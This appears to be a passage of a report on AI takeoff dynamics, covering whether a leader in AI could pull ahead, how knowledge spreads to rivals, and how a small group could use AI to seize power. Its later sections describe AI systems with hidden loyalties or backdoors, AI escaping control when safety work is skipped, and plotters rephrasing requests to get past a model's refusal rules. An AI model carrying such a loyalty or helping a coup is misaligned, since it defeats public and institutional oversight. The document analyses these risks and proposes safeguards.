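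The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If a head start in self-improving tools could ever let a small group take over, this team should have been a good candidate. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Its tools hadn't made the team radically productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson doubted that traveling through time to see modern software would have helped much, because effective tools need "thousands of small insights" that usually come from a large community of builders and users.

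Hanson then listed what determines how far the best competitor gets ahead. The gap is larger if quality depends on a few crucial choices ("lumpy design") and if winning once makes it easier to win again. It is smaller if information leaks, if competitors share standards and if firms need supplies from one another. The ancestor of everything now alive seems to have eliminated all other forms of life, whereas farming and industry spread to many groups. He attributed this difference mainly to information leaking much more easily than it once did, which he found encouraging.

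Yudkowsky accepted every factor on the list but thought it left out the most important one, which he called recursivity: how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. Engelbart's tools helped people write and share documents but didn't make them cleverer, whereas an AI that improved its own design would also become a better designer. Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights to start this process inside a single system, and he thought recursivity explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart didn't. He also expected less sharing than in ordinary science, since AI projects with different values have less reason to help one another than Engelbart had to share the mouse. Hanson answered that he wasn't sure he understood recursivity and didn't see why AIs would gain more from past wins than human teams with good tools do.

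Much of this disagreement is about where the small insights come from. Hanson's argument is stronger against a team of fifty people than against a company with the equivalent of millions of AI researchers, which could produce thousands of small insights without any outside community. But copies of one model are likely to share the same blind spots, and they can't replace customers who find faults by using a product. The automated workforce would therefore help most with improvements that a company can test inside its own data centres. These include most improvements to training methods, but not most improvements to factories and weapons.

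### Why the leading country isn't further ahead

In a 2013 technical report, Yudkowsky raised a puzzle about his own position. If knowledge helps people produce more knowledge, the country that knows the most should pull further and further ahead, but this doesn't happen. At the time, China's economy was growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by about 3%. His answer was that knowledge crosses borders, so China could easily import what others had already worked out. Knowledge can therefore compound for the world as a whole without any one country pulling far ahead. Where little knowledge crossed, as between Europe and the Americas before Columbus, the gaps became very large.

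Does this answer also apply to an AI project that keeps its work secret? A simple model helps. Let $L$ be the leader's stock of knowledge and $F$ the runner-up's. Each stock grows faster the larger it is, and each year the runner-up also copies at a rate $s$ from whatever it lacks:

$$\frac{dL}{dt}=aL^2,\qquad \frac{dF}{dt}=aF^2+s(L-F)$$

If $R=L/F$ is the ratio between the two, then

$$\frac{1}{R}\frac{dR}{dt}=(R-1)(aF-s)$$

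The leader pulls away when $aF$, the runner-up's growth rate from its own work, is higher than $s$. This happens because, in this model, a fast-growing runner-up means an even faster-growing leader. Equivalently, the gap widens if the runner-up's own work doubles its knowledge in less time than it would take to copy half of what it lacks.

An economy growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, which leaves plenty of time for copying. In Chan and colleagues' central case, the doubling time of AI software falls from 4.5 months to about two weeks. A runner-up that could copy half of what it lacked every three months would narrow the gap at first. It would lose ground once its own doublings took less than three months, even if the leader became no more secretive. Yudkowsky's answer therefore depends on copying being faster than progress, which an intelligence explosion could reverse.

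Secrecy makes the reversal come sooner. Countries leak knowledge because they trade, publish and let people move abroad. A closed AI project can stop doing most of this while still reading everything its rivals publish, and the AIs doing its research don't leave for better-paid jobs. But the project would still depend on outside suppliers for chips, and Hanson listed this kind of dependence among the things that keep a winner from getting too far ahead.

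### What language models did to the argument

Large language models don't fully fit either Hanson's or Yudkowsky's view. In a 2008 post called "I Heart Cyc", Hanson praised a project whose staff typed in common-sense knowledge by hand. Language models have since picked up far more of that knowledge by training on text, which supports Yudkowsky's belief in general methods. But the models came from several companies that use similar techniques and sell the results, rather than from one system improving itself in private. The scale of investment is also far beyond that of a small team with a deep insight. Chan and colleagues note that frontier AI companies are investing a larger share of American output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined.

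Yudkowsky has since conceded that deep learning scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than he had argued it would. He takes this to show that reality can be more extreme than he had claimed. He still expects runaway self-improvement from an AI well above the level of the great mathematician John von Neumann, but is less sure about weaker systems. After the release of ChatGPT, Hanson still thought that a sudden takeover by one self-improving AI would require several unlikely things to happen together.

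*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* is a later attempt to score the two men's predictions, and it uses only the debate book to avoid cherry-picking. Scoring their predictions can't settle the main question yet, because that question is about what happens after AI takes over the research.

Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff*, a page on a personal wiki, describes a future in which both men would be partly right. Progress is gradual until AI is almost as generally capable as people, and then one system crosses a threshold and shoots ahead. Today's crowded field would then be poor evidence about how the transition ends. The page also gives what its author takes to be Christiano's reply, that the runners-up would have AI almost as good as the leader's, so they could fight back and would soon reach the leader's earlier level. It also quotes the technology researcher Eric Drexler, who finds it extremely implausible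 that high-level AI will arrive before weaker AI that could already be decisive in the hands of a capable group. If he is right, any contest for control may begin well before an AI can improve itself unaided.

### Computing power as the source of a lead

Some researchers doubt that secrets matter much, because they think the best models are mostly the ones with the most computing power behind them. Mertens and colleagues provide good evidence for this. They estimated how much of a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, came from training compute, from progress shared by the whole field, from the particular company and from the individual model.

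Across all 809 models, computing power explained about a third of the differences in scores, and the company explained about 14%. Computing power mattered far more at the frontier, where it accounted for 77% of the performance of Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first part of the period, and 88% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best in the last part. GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much training compute as Llama 2 70B. Private know-how also mattered, since the most efficient company needed only about a sixtieth of the computing power that small developers needed for the same score. But it mainly helped companies use less computing power to build models below the frontier.

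If computing power limits the pace of AI progress, a small team won't overtake everyone else just by having a secret insight. That removes one of the classic routes to takeover but makes another more plausible. A company or state that controlled most of the world's advanced chips could keep its lead even if its ideas leaked, because rivals wouldn't have the hardware to use them fully. The spread of knowledge would then do less to keep power divided than sceptics usually hope. Outsiders would get some warning, though, because data centres take a long time to build and are hard to hide.

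The evidence has gaps on some of the points that matter most for takeover. Leading companies rarely publish how much computing power they use, so several figures for closed models are outside estimates. The results barely changed when Mertens and colleagues left those models out, but doing so also removed much of the frontier. The estimated company effects for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are so imprecise that they are consistent with either no advantage or a very large advantage over a small developer. The main analysis also excludes reasoning models, which do extra computation before answering. When the researchers added ten of them, frontier progress depended less on scale, though scale was still the largest factor.

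A company can also have a lead in a narrow skill that a single broad test doesn't show. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, company know-how mattered somewhat more than on the broad test, and the efficiency gap between models from the same company was 186-fold instead of 41-fold. Mertens and colleagues suspect that some developers deliberately targeted mathematics. A company could do the same with a more dangerous skill, such as breaking into computers.

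More importantly, the 80–90% share comes from a period in which developers could keep buying more chips, but nobody could increase the supply 5,000-fold in a few months. In an intelligence explosion driven by software, most progress would have to come from better techniques, so ideas could matter much more than they did between 2022 and 2025. Computing power would still limit how many ideas a company could test, unless small experiments are a good guide to very large models. The most dangerous leader would probably have both the best ideas and the most chips to test them on.

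### How crowded the frontier is

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score, which shows which model has led and for how long. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From then until June 2026, 17 more models took the lead and held it for a median of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest of these later leads, at 98 days.

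The leading company has changed less often than the leading model. Epoch AI's list of record-setting models since September 2024 has 13 entries, ten from OpenAI, two from Google and one from Anthropic, so many of the changes at the top were OpenAI replacing its own model. Up to June 2026, OpenAI led for three stretches of between six and seven months, separated by two Google leads of two or three weeks each. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 then took first place.

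Even that handover was close. An earlier edition of the index put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro slightly above Fable 5, and the two scores are well within each other's margins of error. Epoch AI counts any rise in the estimated score as a new lead, and notes that several leads would last moderately longer if it required a statistically significant difference.

Three companies made all the record-setting models, but by early August 2026 eight companies had released a model within nine points of the record: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The record has risen by about 14 points a year, so nine points is less than eight months of progress. The frontier is more concentrated by country. Epoch AI reports that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have been behind by an average of seven months, with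 a range of four to 14. Models with published weights have been only about four months behind the frontier since January 2026, according to Epoch AI.

These lags are based on when each company released a model of a given quality. They don't show whether a rival could have built its model without learning from the leader's products, or whether it could keep up if the leader stopped releasing them. A rival that is four months behind while it can study the leader's models might be much further behind without them. The index also combines many skills, so it could miss a large lead in AI research, the skill that matters most for an intelligence explosion.

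### Models that stay inside

These measures cover only public models, and companies often have better ones. OpenAI reported spending six months on testing and safety work before releasing GPT-4. In 2025 it had a model that reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, but it planned to wait months before releasing it. Acharya and Delaney use this example in *The Hidden AI Frontier* to argue that companies increasingly keep systems "considerably ahead" of public ones. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) adds that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also seem to have been in use inside their companies before release.

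These cases suggest gaps of weeks to several months, but nobody outside the companies has a reliable average. The known delays come from models that companies eventually released or chose to talk about. A model used only for a company's own research might never appear in the record. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that outsiders may find the abilities of the most advanced unreleased models especially hard to assess. It also distinguishes unreleased models from models that do privileged work inside a company, such as writing training code, because a company can also give that work to a public model. A short release delay therefore doesn't prove that AI is doing little of the company's research.

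The delay may grow as AI gets better at research. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 researchers gave a clear answer about what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep such models internal, and a fifth expected a public release. Some thought it would vary by company. Others thought a company might sell a weaker version and keep the full one, partly because competitors can train their own models on the outputs of any model they can use. Twenty people's expectations are weak evidence, but companies do have an incentive to keep a model secret if it speeds up research, because that may be worth more to them than selling it.

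Holding models back distorts the apparent size of a lead only if some companies do it more than others. If the leader and the runner-up both wait six months, the public ranking shows roughly the right gap, even though both are further along than it shows. If only the leader waits, its real lead is up to six months longer than it looks. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that internal use is "upstream" of public releases, since the systems companies use privately shape what they can release later and when. A leader that used its best AI only for research might release nothing for a while, and would then appear to fall behind on a public index while its real lead was growing.

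## How fast knowledge spreads from the leader to others

Even if a leader tries to keep its discoveries secret, rivals can learn from the people it has to employ and the products it usually has to sell. Whether they learn enough to keep up depends on how quickly they can copy from each source, and on whether a fast transition speeds up copying too.

### The channels

The leader can stop publishing its research almost overnight, which closes one channel through which knowledge reaches rivals. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) described researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presenting their latest work at conferences. Bostrom points out that even an originator that hides nothing gets a short monopoly, because rivals need time to understand a published idea and build it into their own systems. Rivals that do original research have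 the skills to copy faster. In 2017 the main drawback of secrecy was that it made recruitment harder, since good researchers wanted a reputation and preferred employers who let them publish. AI systems don't need a reputation to get work, so this drawback shrinks as they take over the research.

Products are harder to hide because the leader makes money by selling them. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it included a graph showing that scores rose with the amount of computation the model did before answering. Rivals could see from the graph which approach to try, and Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thinks this made similar systems much easier to build. Rivals can learn even more from a physical product, such as a chip or a robot, because they can buy it and take it apart. How fast knowledge spreads this way depends on how long engineers need to turn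 such clues into a working copy. The leader can prevent this spread only by not selling its best products, which means giving up the income.

A rival can also train its own model on the leader's answers, which is called distillation. Fast Company Middle East describes Google's complaints about companies that collect huge sets of responses by sending models prompts designed to extract their reasoning. How fast this works depends on how many answers the rival can collect before the leader notices, and on how long the training run takes. The leader can hide the model's reasoning and close suspicious accounts, but it still has to give paying customers answers. Rivals can't distil a model that the leader keeps in-house. Distillation passes on a model's abilities without revealing how its makers achieved them, so a rival that relies on it needs access to each new model.

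People take ideas with them when they change jobs, and Bostrom counts the movement of staff and interns among the important ways that ideas spread. A researcher who resigns may have to wait out a notice period and then explain the work to new colleagues who use different code and hardware. These steps don't become ten times faster when research does. A leader can slow this spread with high pay and strict contracts, but it can't stop it while it depends on thousands of people. Once it has replaced those people with AI, it can mostly prevent ideas from leaving this way.

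Spying also moves at a human pace. Kokotajlo expected that in a much faster world it would lag behind research, because people would still work in the same kinds of institutions and use much the same internet. He wasn't very confident, since new AI tools might make spying easier or harder.

Theft of weights is different, because a thief with enough chips can use them immediately. The stolen copy soon goes out of date, though. On Chan and colleagues' central figures, when the leader completes its ninth doubling of software quality, its software is about 14 times as good as a copy stolen three months earlier. But the thief can improve its copy too. If it has as much computing power as the leader, its lag shrinks to the age of the copy plus the time it takes to get the copy working, however far behind it was before. A single theft late in the transition could therefore undo years of secrecy.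 Better security can make theft much harder, but only if the leader has it in place before it has anything worth stealing.

Finally, rivals can make the same discoveries themselves. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and within a week the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5, which many people on social media called a cut-price alternative. Fast Company Middle East notes that nobody has suggested GLM-5 borrowed anything from Opus, and a week would have been too short to copy it. GLM-5 was less capable, scoring almost nine points lower on Epoch AI's index, a gap equal to more than seven months of progress at the recent rate. How quickly a rival rediscovers something depends on its own researchers, AI and computing power, so the leader can't prevent this by keeping secrets. It would have to act against the rival directly, for example by buying up chips, lobbying for export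 controls or sabotaging the rival's work.

### Davidson and Kokotajlo on copying during an explosion

In 2025, Davidson and Kokotajlo argued about how much knowledge would still spread during an intelligence explosion. Davidson had asked whether the country that leads in AI could outgrow the rest of the world, and he thought the best reason to doubt it was that other countries would copy the leader's technology. Like Yudkowsky, he pointed to the rapid growth of countries that imported their technology, such as China. He also expected the leader's own companies to spread its technology. An American AI company would have plenty of expert advice to sell, but most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. The company could make a lot of money by showing German workers how to build better robots with German machines, which would leave the robots in Germany.

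Kokotajlo replied that copying happens at the speed of the people doing it. Suppose China is advancing at a hundred times the normal speed and sells a new product abroad. Foreign engineers still have to take it apart, work out the ideas behind it and change their own production lines, which takes them about as long as it does now. If they need a year, China will have made what would normally be a century of progress in that time.

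Kokotajlo argued that once AI does all the research, no human needs to know the most important secrets, and a human spy can't get a job in a company staffed by AI. He thought it would be much easier to stop AIs from leaking than to stop a whole industry of people, and that hackers would have a harder time against a target with better AI than theirs. He concluded that even a small country could outgrow everyone else if it had a big enough head start and nobody attacked or blockaded it. He thought a head start of years would definitely be enough, and one of months might be.

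Davidson agreed that spying and hacking would decline, but he thought they accounted for only a small part of the spread. He suspected that OpenAI's rivals had learned more from o1 as a product, and from what OpenAI published about it, than from spying. He also didn't see why copying should speed up less than inventing. Copiers do the same kind of work as inventors but start with extra clues, so if AI makes inventors a hundred times faster, it should do the same for copiers.

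After several replies, Kokotajlo and Davidson realised they had been imagining different followers. Kokotajlo's follower had only human engineers, while Davidson's had AI about six months behind the leader's and could perhaps rent the leader's AI as well. Kokotajlo then agreed that copying might speed up almost a hundredfold if other countries had equally good AI, but he didn't expect them to have it in time. His rough guide was *AI 2027*, a scenario he had co-written, in which a project six months behind still doesn't have AI as good as the best human researchers when AI is speeding up the leader's algorithmic progress a hundredfold. Even if a follower needed only a month or two to copy a product, the product would probably be obsolete by then.

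Davidson estimated that a six-month lag in such a scenario would mean a millionfold gap in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better software. He compared this to having a thousand times as many researchers, who also think four times as fast and are much smarter. He accepted that copying could well be too slow to close a gap that large. But he expected the software explosion to level off, after which a follower would soon have AI about as good as the leader's. If industry still needed many more years to transform, the follower might have time to catch up.

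Kokotajlo doubted that the leader would leave a rival alone for that long. He expected industry to take off while the software explosion was still going on. He also thought a leader who saw a rival six months behind would use the time to hold it back, perhaps with new weapons or political manoeuvres. Davidson said Kokotajlo's strongest argument was that the leader could prolong its monopoly through sabotage. By the end, Davidson found it more plausible than before that a single company could outgrow the world, although he would still have bet against it.

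They didn't settle whether followers could rent the leader's AI and use it to copy the leader's inventions. A single company that owned both the best AI and the inventions made with it would have a strong reason to forbid this. Several competing companies might sell to anyone who paid, and Davidson thought the American government would have to restrict their sales to keep the technology in the country.

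### How good the follower's AI has to be

The two positions depend on how capable the follower's AI is while the leader is pulling ahead, and a rough calculation shows how capable it would need to be. Suppose that the leader advances at $v$ times today's pace. Unaided, the follower's researchers could make discoveries at today's pace, and its AI makes them $u$ times as productive. Copying an advance takes a fraction $c$ of the work of discovering it. The follower then keeps up if

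$$\frac{u}{c}\ge v$$

If the leader moves at 100 times today's pace and copying a discovery takes a tenth of the work of making it, the follower needs AI that makes its engineers ten times as productive to keep up. Without AI, its engineers would cover only ten years of progress in a year while the leader covers a hundred. Kokotajlo reads *AI 2027* as giving the leader a research speed-up about 100 times the follower's. In that case, the follower would keep up only if copying took less than 1% of the work of discovery.

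Secrecy slows the spread of knowledge by raising $c$. Copying a published method may take very little work, but a rival trying to match an unreleased system it has never seen has to do nearly all the work itself, so $c$ is close to 1.

There is already some evidence that a follower's AI can speed up copying. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 report on GLM-5.3, a later Z.ai model that anyone can download. Firefox's developers publish security fixes before users receive them in an update. GLM-5.3, though well behind the frontier, used such fixes as clues to reverse engineer working attacks on six releases of the browser, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. This task favours AI because the model can check on a computer whether an attack works, whereas anyone copying a robot needs parts and a factory.

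The same formula shows what happens if the leader's progress levels off. Suppose the leader is 50 years ahead at today's pace of progress, copying takes a tenth of the work, and the follower's AI makes its researchers 20 times as productive. The follower then covers 200 years of progress per year and can copy everything in three months. Davidson's argument holds only if the follower is left undisturbed for those three months and can build what it has learned to design.

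### Spinning machines and atomic bombs

In the eighteenth century, Britain banned the export of textile machinery and forbade skilled workers to take their trades abroad. Kokotajlo mentions these laws as a failed attempt to hoard technology, since spies and entrepreneurs got blueprints and expertise past customs. Samuel Slater, the best-known of the workers who emigrated, had been an apprentice in a mill that used Richard Arkwright's spinning machines. He sailed to America in 1789 and joined a Rhode Island firm. It already had imitations of the machines but couldn't run them successfully, so Slater rebuilt them largely from memory.

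The firm roughly had the design but still needed someone who knew how to make it work. The ban failed because such people could leave, and automation would stop knowledge from spreading that way. Kokotajlo similarly says that entire economies are much leakier than AI projects. The ban also looks less useless given that Americans took about two decades to successfully copy the machine Arkwright had patented in 1769. Such a delay would be far more valuable to a leader whose technology was advancing a hundred times faster.

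The Soviet Union had much better access to its rival's secrets through its spies inside the Manhattan Project. One of them, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, gave it a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. The first Soviet bomb closely followed the American design, but the Soviet Union didn't test it until August 1949, four years after the first American test. Kokotajlo takes this as evidence that a lead of several years can survive spying.

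It can, but the delay had little to do with missing ideas. The Soviet Union had to find uranium and build reactors and chemical plants before it had enough plutonium for a bomb. A rival that had stolen an AI's weights but lacked chips would be in a similar position. A rival with large data centres already running could use the weights within days, so the four years are a poor guide to how soon it would benefit from the theft. The case also doesn't show whether four years was long enough to win, since the United States didn't use its monopoly to disarm the Soviet Union.

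Both cases support Kokotajlo's claim that people copy slowly, even when they have stolen designs. Neither case involved AI, so neither is evidence about Davidson's claim that AI would speed up copying.

### How far behind followers have been

The record of AI companies copying one another is more relevant, although people have still directed most of the work. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, took more than a year to match GPT-4. They caught up faster with reasoning models. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis based on the WeirdML benchmark, puts the first really capable open reasoning model, DeepSeek's R1, four months after the preview of OpenAI's o1. OpenAI had shown what o1 could do but had not published the full method, so DeepSeek was able to catch up using only the product and a few clues.

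A rival may reproduce the idea behind a product long before it can offer customers something equally useful, so R1 may make imitation look easier than it is. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. They have a higher opinion of GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, which can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow quickly.

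The most detailed comparison of hacking skills is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, some easy enough for a technically minded beginner and others requiring an expert. It also tested whether the models could carry out whole attacks unaided on simulated company networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The table shows the results alongside Epoch AI's measurements.

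| Test | Lag of the best open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General abilities, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| General abilities, January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Short cyber tasks, 2026 | 4 months | AISI |
| Attack on a simulated network, 2026 | almost 7 months | AISI |
| Cyber index, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Furniture assembly from photos, September 2026 | about 7 months | Epoch AI |

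The lag figures for general abilities are probably too low. Epoch AI re-estimates every model's score many times from resampled test results, and counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of these estimates. If the open model's best estimate has to be higher than the closed model's, the lag in 2026 grows from four months to six. The average gap was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at the recent rate. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, but also warns that private testers often run open models through outside providers, whose versions may perform worse than the originals.

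AISI found that open models' lag behind closed models in cyber ability had shrunk from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months. It thinks its tests slightly underestimate open models, because it made no special effort to get their best performance. But it doesn't treat the shrinking lag as a forecast. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen, and the open models it tested had only matched closed models from before those jumps. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also judged the best of these open models, GLM-5.2, to be significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

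Still, the followers have stayed this close with far fewer resources. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (which makes the GLM models) combined. Staying several months behind therefore seems to cost less than a tenth as much as leading, which supports Davidson's view that copying is much cheaper than discovery. The comparison is crude because AI companies also need computing power to serve customers, and Anthropic has many more customers.

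Older AI spreads well beyond the runner-up. Epoch AI finds that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year, and AISI notes that nobody can take back a model's weights once people have downloaded them. In ordinary times, this gives many people useful AI. In a fast transition, however, a million people with year-old AI might barely constrain the leader, though a single rival a few weeks behind could constrain it seriously.

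### What openness does to the race

A leader could also share its knowledge deliberately. Bostrom uses "openness" mostly to mean releasing source code and publishing ideas as soon as practicable. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their computing power and data. More of them then stay close to the frontier, and the leader is less likely to get far enough ahead to monopolise the benefits. Bostrom thinks openness also makes a singleton less likely, including one that many people shape together.

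He also sees a drawback in this, because a leader can use its lead to work on safety. Suppose a team needs six months to build and test controls after finishing the rest of its AI. A team that is a year ahead can wait, but a team that is a month ahead has to skip the controls or let someone else pass it. It faces the same choice if a safe AI would run a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. The more competitors there are, the more likely at least one is to go ahead without safeguards. Openness may therefore make it harder for a group of people to take over, but more likely that an AI escapes control.

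Some people favor openness in the hope that many rival AIs would keep a dangerous one in check. Bostrom finds this argument quite problematic because developers who share code may all build on the same design, and their AIs could then have the same flaw.

Openness also changes who is likely to lead, and its effect depends on what is scarce. If chips are scarce, openness favours whoever can buy or control the most of them, mostly governments and companies that are already powerful. If computing power is plentiful and only one idea is missing, openness would make it more likely that a small group gains control of the future. When every project works in secret, each has to make all the discoveries itself, so a team twice as large has more than twice the chance of finishing first. When everyone publishes, the winner only has to add the last idea to a shared stock, so a small team's chance is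 roughly proportional to its size.

Bostrom suggests that a project could publish at first and stop later, since ideas published long before the final stage would probably have spread by then anyway. In Kokotajlo's 2019 scenario, the leading companies "go quiet" in this way early in the transition. But a project that can stop sharing at the critical moment hasn't made a credible promise to share. Openness was part of OpenAI's brand when Bostrom was writing, but the company now does not release the weights of its leading models.

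A project can also be open about what its AI can do without revealing how the AI works. Bostrom thinks this would help society prepare and would show a government when it needs to step in to keep control of advanced AI. Publishing the methods would make it harder for a government to take control, because developers in other countries would have them too.

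## Whether the leading group can act as one

So far this report has treated the leader as a single actor that keeps its discoveries to itself and stays ahead. A real leader would be a company with thousands of employees or a state with millions of citizens, and some of these people would object to taking over the world. They could refuse to help, tell the press or join a rival. AI might let the leader do without them, but the leader would then have to rely on the AI.

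### Why rulers have needed other people

In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist civil servant, as chancellor. The army's leading generals declined to defend the elected government, which fled. But a general strike cut off Berlin's water, electricity and trains. Officials ignored Kapp's orders, the central bank refused to give him money, and he gave up after four days.

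Kapp had enough soldiers to take the capital, but he needed many more people to govern it. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that even a dictator depends on supporters who run the state and put down revolts, and that those supporters can desert or overthrow him. Foreign conquerors need such people too. Britain governed India largely with Indian soldiers and clerks.

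This check often fails. Many dictators have died in office of old age. A soldier who wants to refuse an order has to guess whether others will refuse too, because he may be shot if he refuses alone. A ruler can therefore often keep control by paying the right people and frightening the rest. But a leader who wanted to take over the world would have to give unusually extreme orders, such as to attack a nuclear power or disarm their own government, and many people would have to carry them out.

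### AI that obeys particular people

*AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, explains how AI could remove this check. Someone planning a coup today has to win over many people, any of whom might refuse or reveal the plan. Once AI can do those people's work, the plotter needs only the AI, and the outcome depends on whom it obeys.

The simplest danger is AI that is openly loyal to one person. A head of state might replace soldiers and officials with systems that follow the head of state's orders, even illegal ones. The chief executive of an AI company could replace research staff in the same way.

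AI could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to respect the law and the public interest while working for a small group. A human spy ring is hard to expand because every new recruit might give it away, but Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that a whole AI workforce could descend from a few compromised systems. Foreign governments or officials might plant such a loyalty, but the three researchers think the leaders of AI projects present the greatest risk, especially leaders who have already replaced their employees with AI that obeys only them. Few people would then be in a position to notice a hidden loyalty.

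Exclusive access to the best AI could be enough for a takeover, even if the AI has no special loyalty to the people using it. If a few executives or officials have the best AI before anyone else, they can use it to plan strategy, write propaganda and look for legal weaknesses in the constitution. In the extreme case, one person would have millions of superintelligent systems helping with a coup, while everyone who might resist had older AI or none. Keeping the best models inside the company makes this more likely.

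A plotter wouldn't have to automate a whole army, since a few battalions have carried out successful coups when the rest of the army stood aside. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a company at the technological frontier might even build an automated force from scratch if industry grew fast enough.

A country that gained a decisive lead over the rest of the world could quickly lose it to a handful of its own citizens. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call this a "snap coup". For example, an engineer or a hacker could put a backdoor into the AI system, and whoever controlled it could override every political and military authority. They doubt that a state that won an AI race would remain stable, especially if it was a democracy.

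A leader needs people's cooperation in order to replace them. Generals have to accept robot soldiers, and engineers have to build them. They might well do so for ordinary reasons, such as saving soldiers' lives or keeping up with a rival, without anyone asking them to support a coup. Replacing physical work is harder. An automated army needs fuel, spare parts and repairs, and until machines can provide these, technicians and dockers can refuse to work, as Berlin's workers did in 1920. A very fast transition may add to this problem, because the leader could have a loyal AI research staff within months and still depend on a human army.

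Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose safeguards for both developers and governments:

- Developers should train AI to obey the law and to refuse to help with coups, and should write these rules into their contracts with governments.
- Independent teams should test whether models follow the rules, and should search the models, their training data and the training code for hidden loyalties.
- Security should stop even a company's senior executives from tampering with a model or using a version without safeguards.
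- Several independent bodies should have access to the best AI, so that no small group has it alone.
- Governments should buy military AI from more than one supplier and let nobody command enough of it to stage a coup.
- Governments should also avoid merging AI development into a single project unless other risks make this necessary.

Some of these measures are easier to carry out than others. Buying from two suppliers is ordinary procurement. A rule against helping with coups has to withstand repeated attempts, because a plotter can rephrase a request to a model a thousand times, whereas asking a colonel even once is dangerous. An AI that obeys the law gives little protection if the leader can change the law first, although doing so takes time and attracts attention. Giving more bodies access to the best AI creates more places to steal it from.

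### A company and a country

A company has no army or police, but it is much easier to hold together than a country. A leading AI developer has a few thousand employees under one chief executive, who can fire objectors and keep a sensitive project secret from most of the staff. Many employees also own shares that will rise in value if the company wins.

A large state has both, along with far more money and the power to seize chips and data centres. But it also has courts, competing agencies, opposition parties and voters. In January 1946, when the United States was the only nuclear power, thousands of American soldiers from Manila to Frankfurt demonstrated, demanding to be sent home. A government trying to conquer the world with its nuclear monopoly would have needed those soldiers to stay.

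Secrecy can help a state act with some of the unity of a company. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, most of whom didn't know what they were making, and Harry Truman got a full briefing on it only after he became president. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) expect a race between countries to encourage this kind of secrecy, which conflicts with the openness that public debate and accountability require.

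The group best placed for a takeover would therefore be a small faction that controlled a state's AI project. It would have a company's unity and at least some of a state's resources. This is a good reason to worry about a single national project, even one that a democratic government starts to protect itself from a foreign rival.

### Staff who can still refuse

In 2026, AI companies still needed their staff. Even at Anthropic, AI completed only about a quarter of research work without close supervision in August. Some employees objected publicly. NDTV reported in September that Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned before his equity vested, warning that AI could kill all humans. In October, current and former AI company staff took their concerns to the New York City Council, according to the television station KSAT.

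These cases show that people with inside knowledge can leave and speak freely, and that at least one was willing to lose money to do so. They are weaker evidence that staff can stop a company from doing something. When someone resigns, the company loses only one person's work, and it also has one fewer critic inside. If the most worried employees keep leaving, those who remain may be more willing to go along with a plan that those who left would have refused.

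Staff have had more influence when they acted together. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google decided not to renew it. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. In that case, employees used their power to support a leader against the board that was supposed to oversee him, so a leader's need for staff cooperation is a check on him only if staff want to withhold it.

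The threat worked because OpenAI couldn't have replaced almost its whole staff at once. A company whose AI could do their jobs would lose much less if they left. The share of Anthropic's research done by AI rose steeply during 2026, so staff could lose most of their bargaining power within a year or two, before anyone has asked them to do anything they would refuse.

### Why central control may become more efficient

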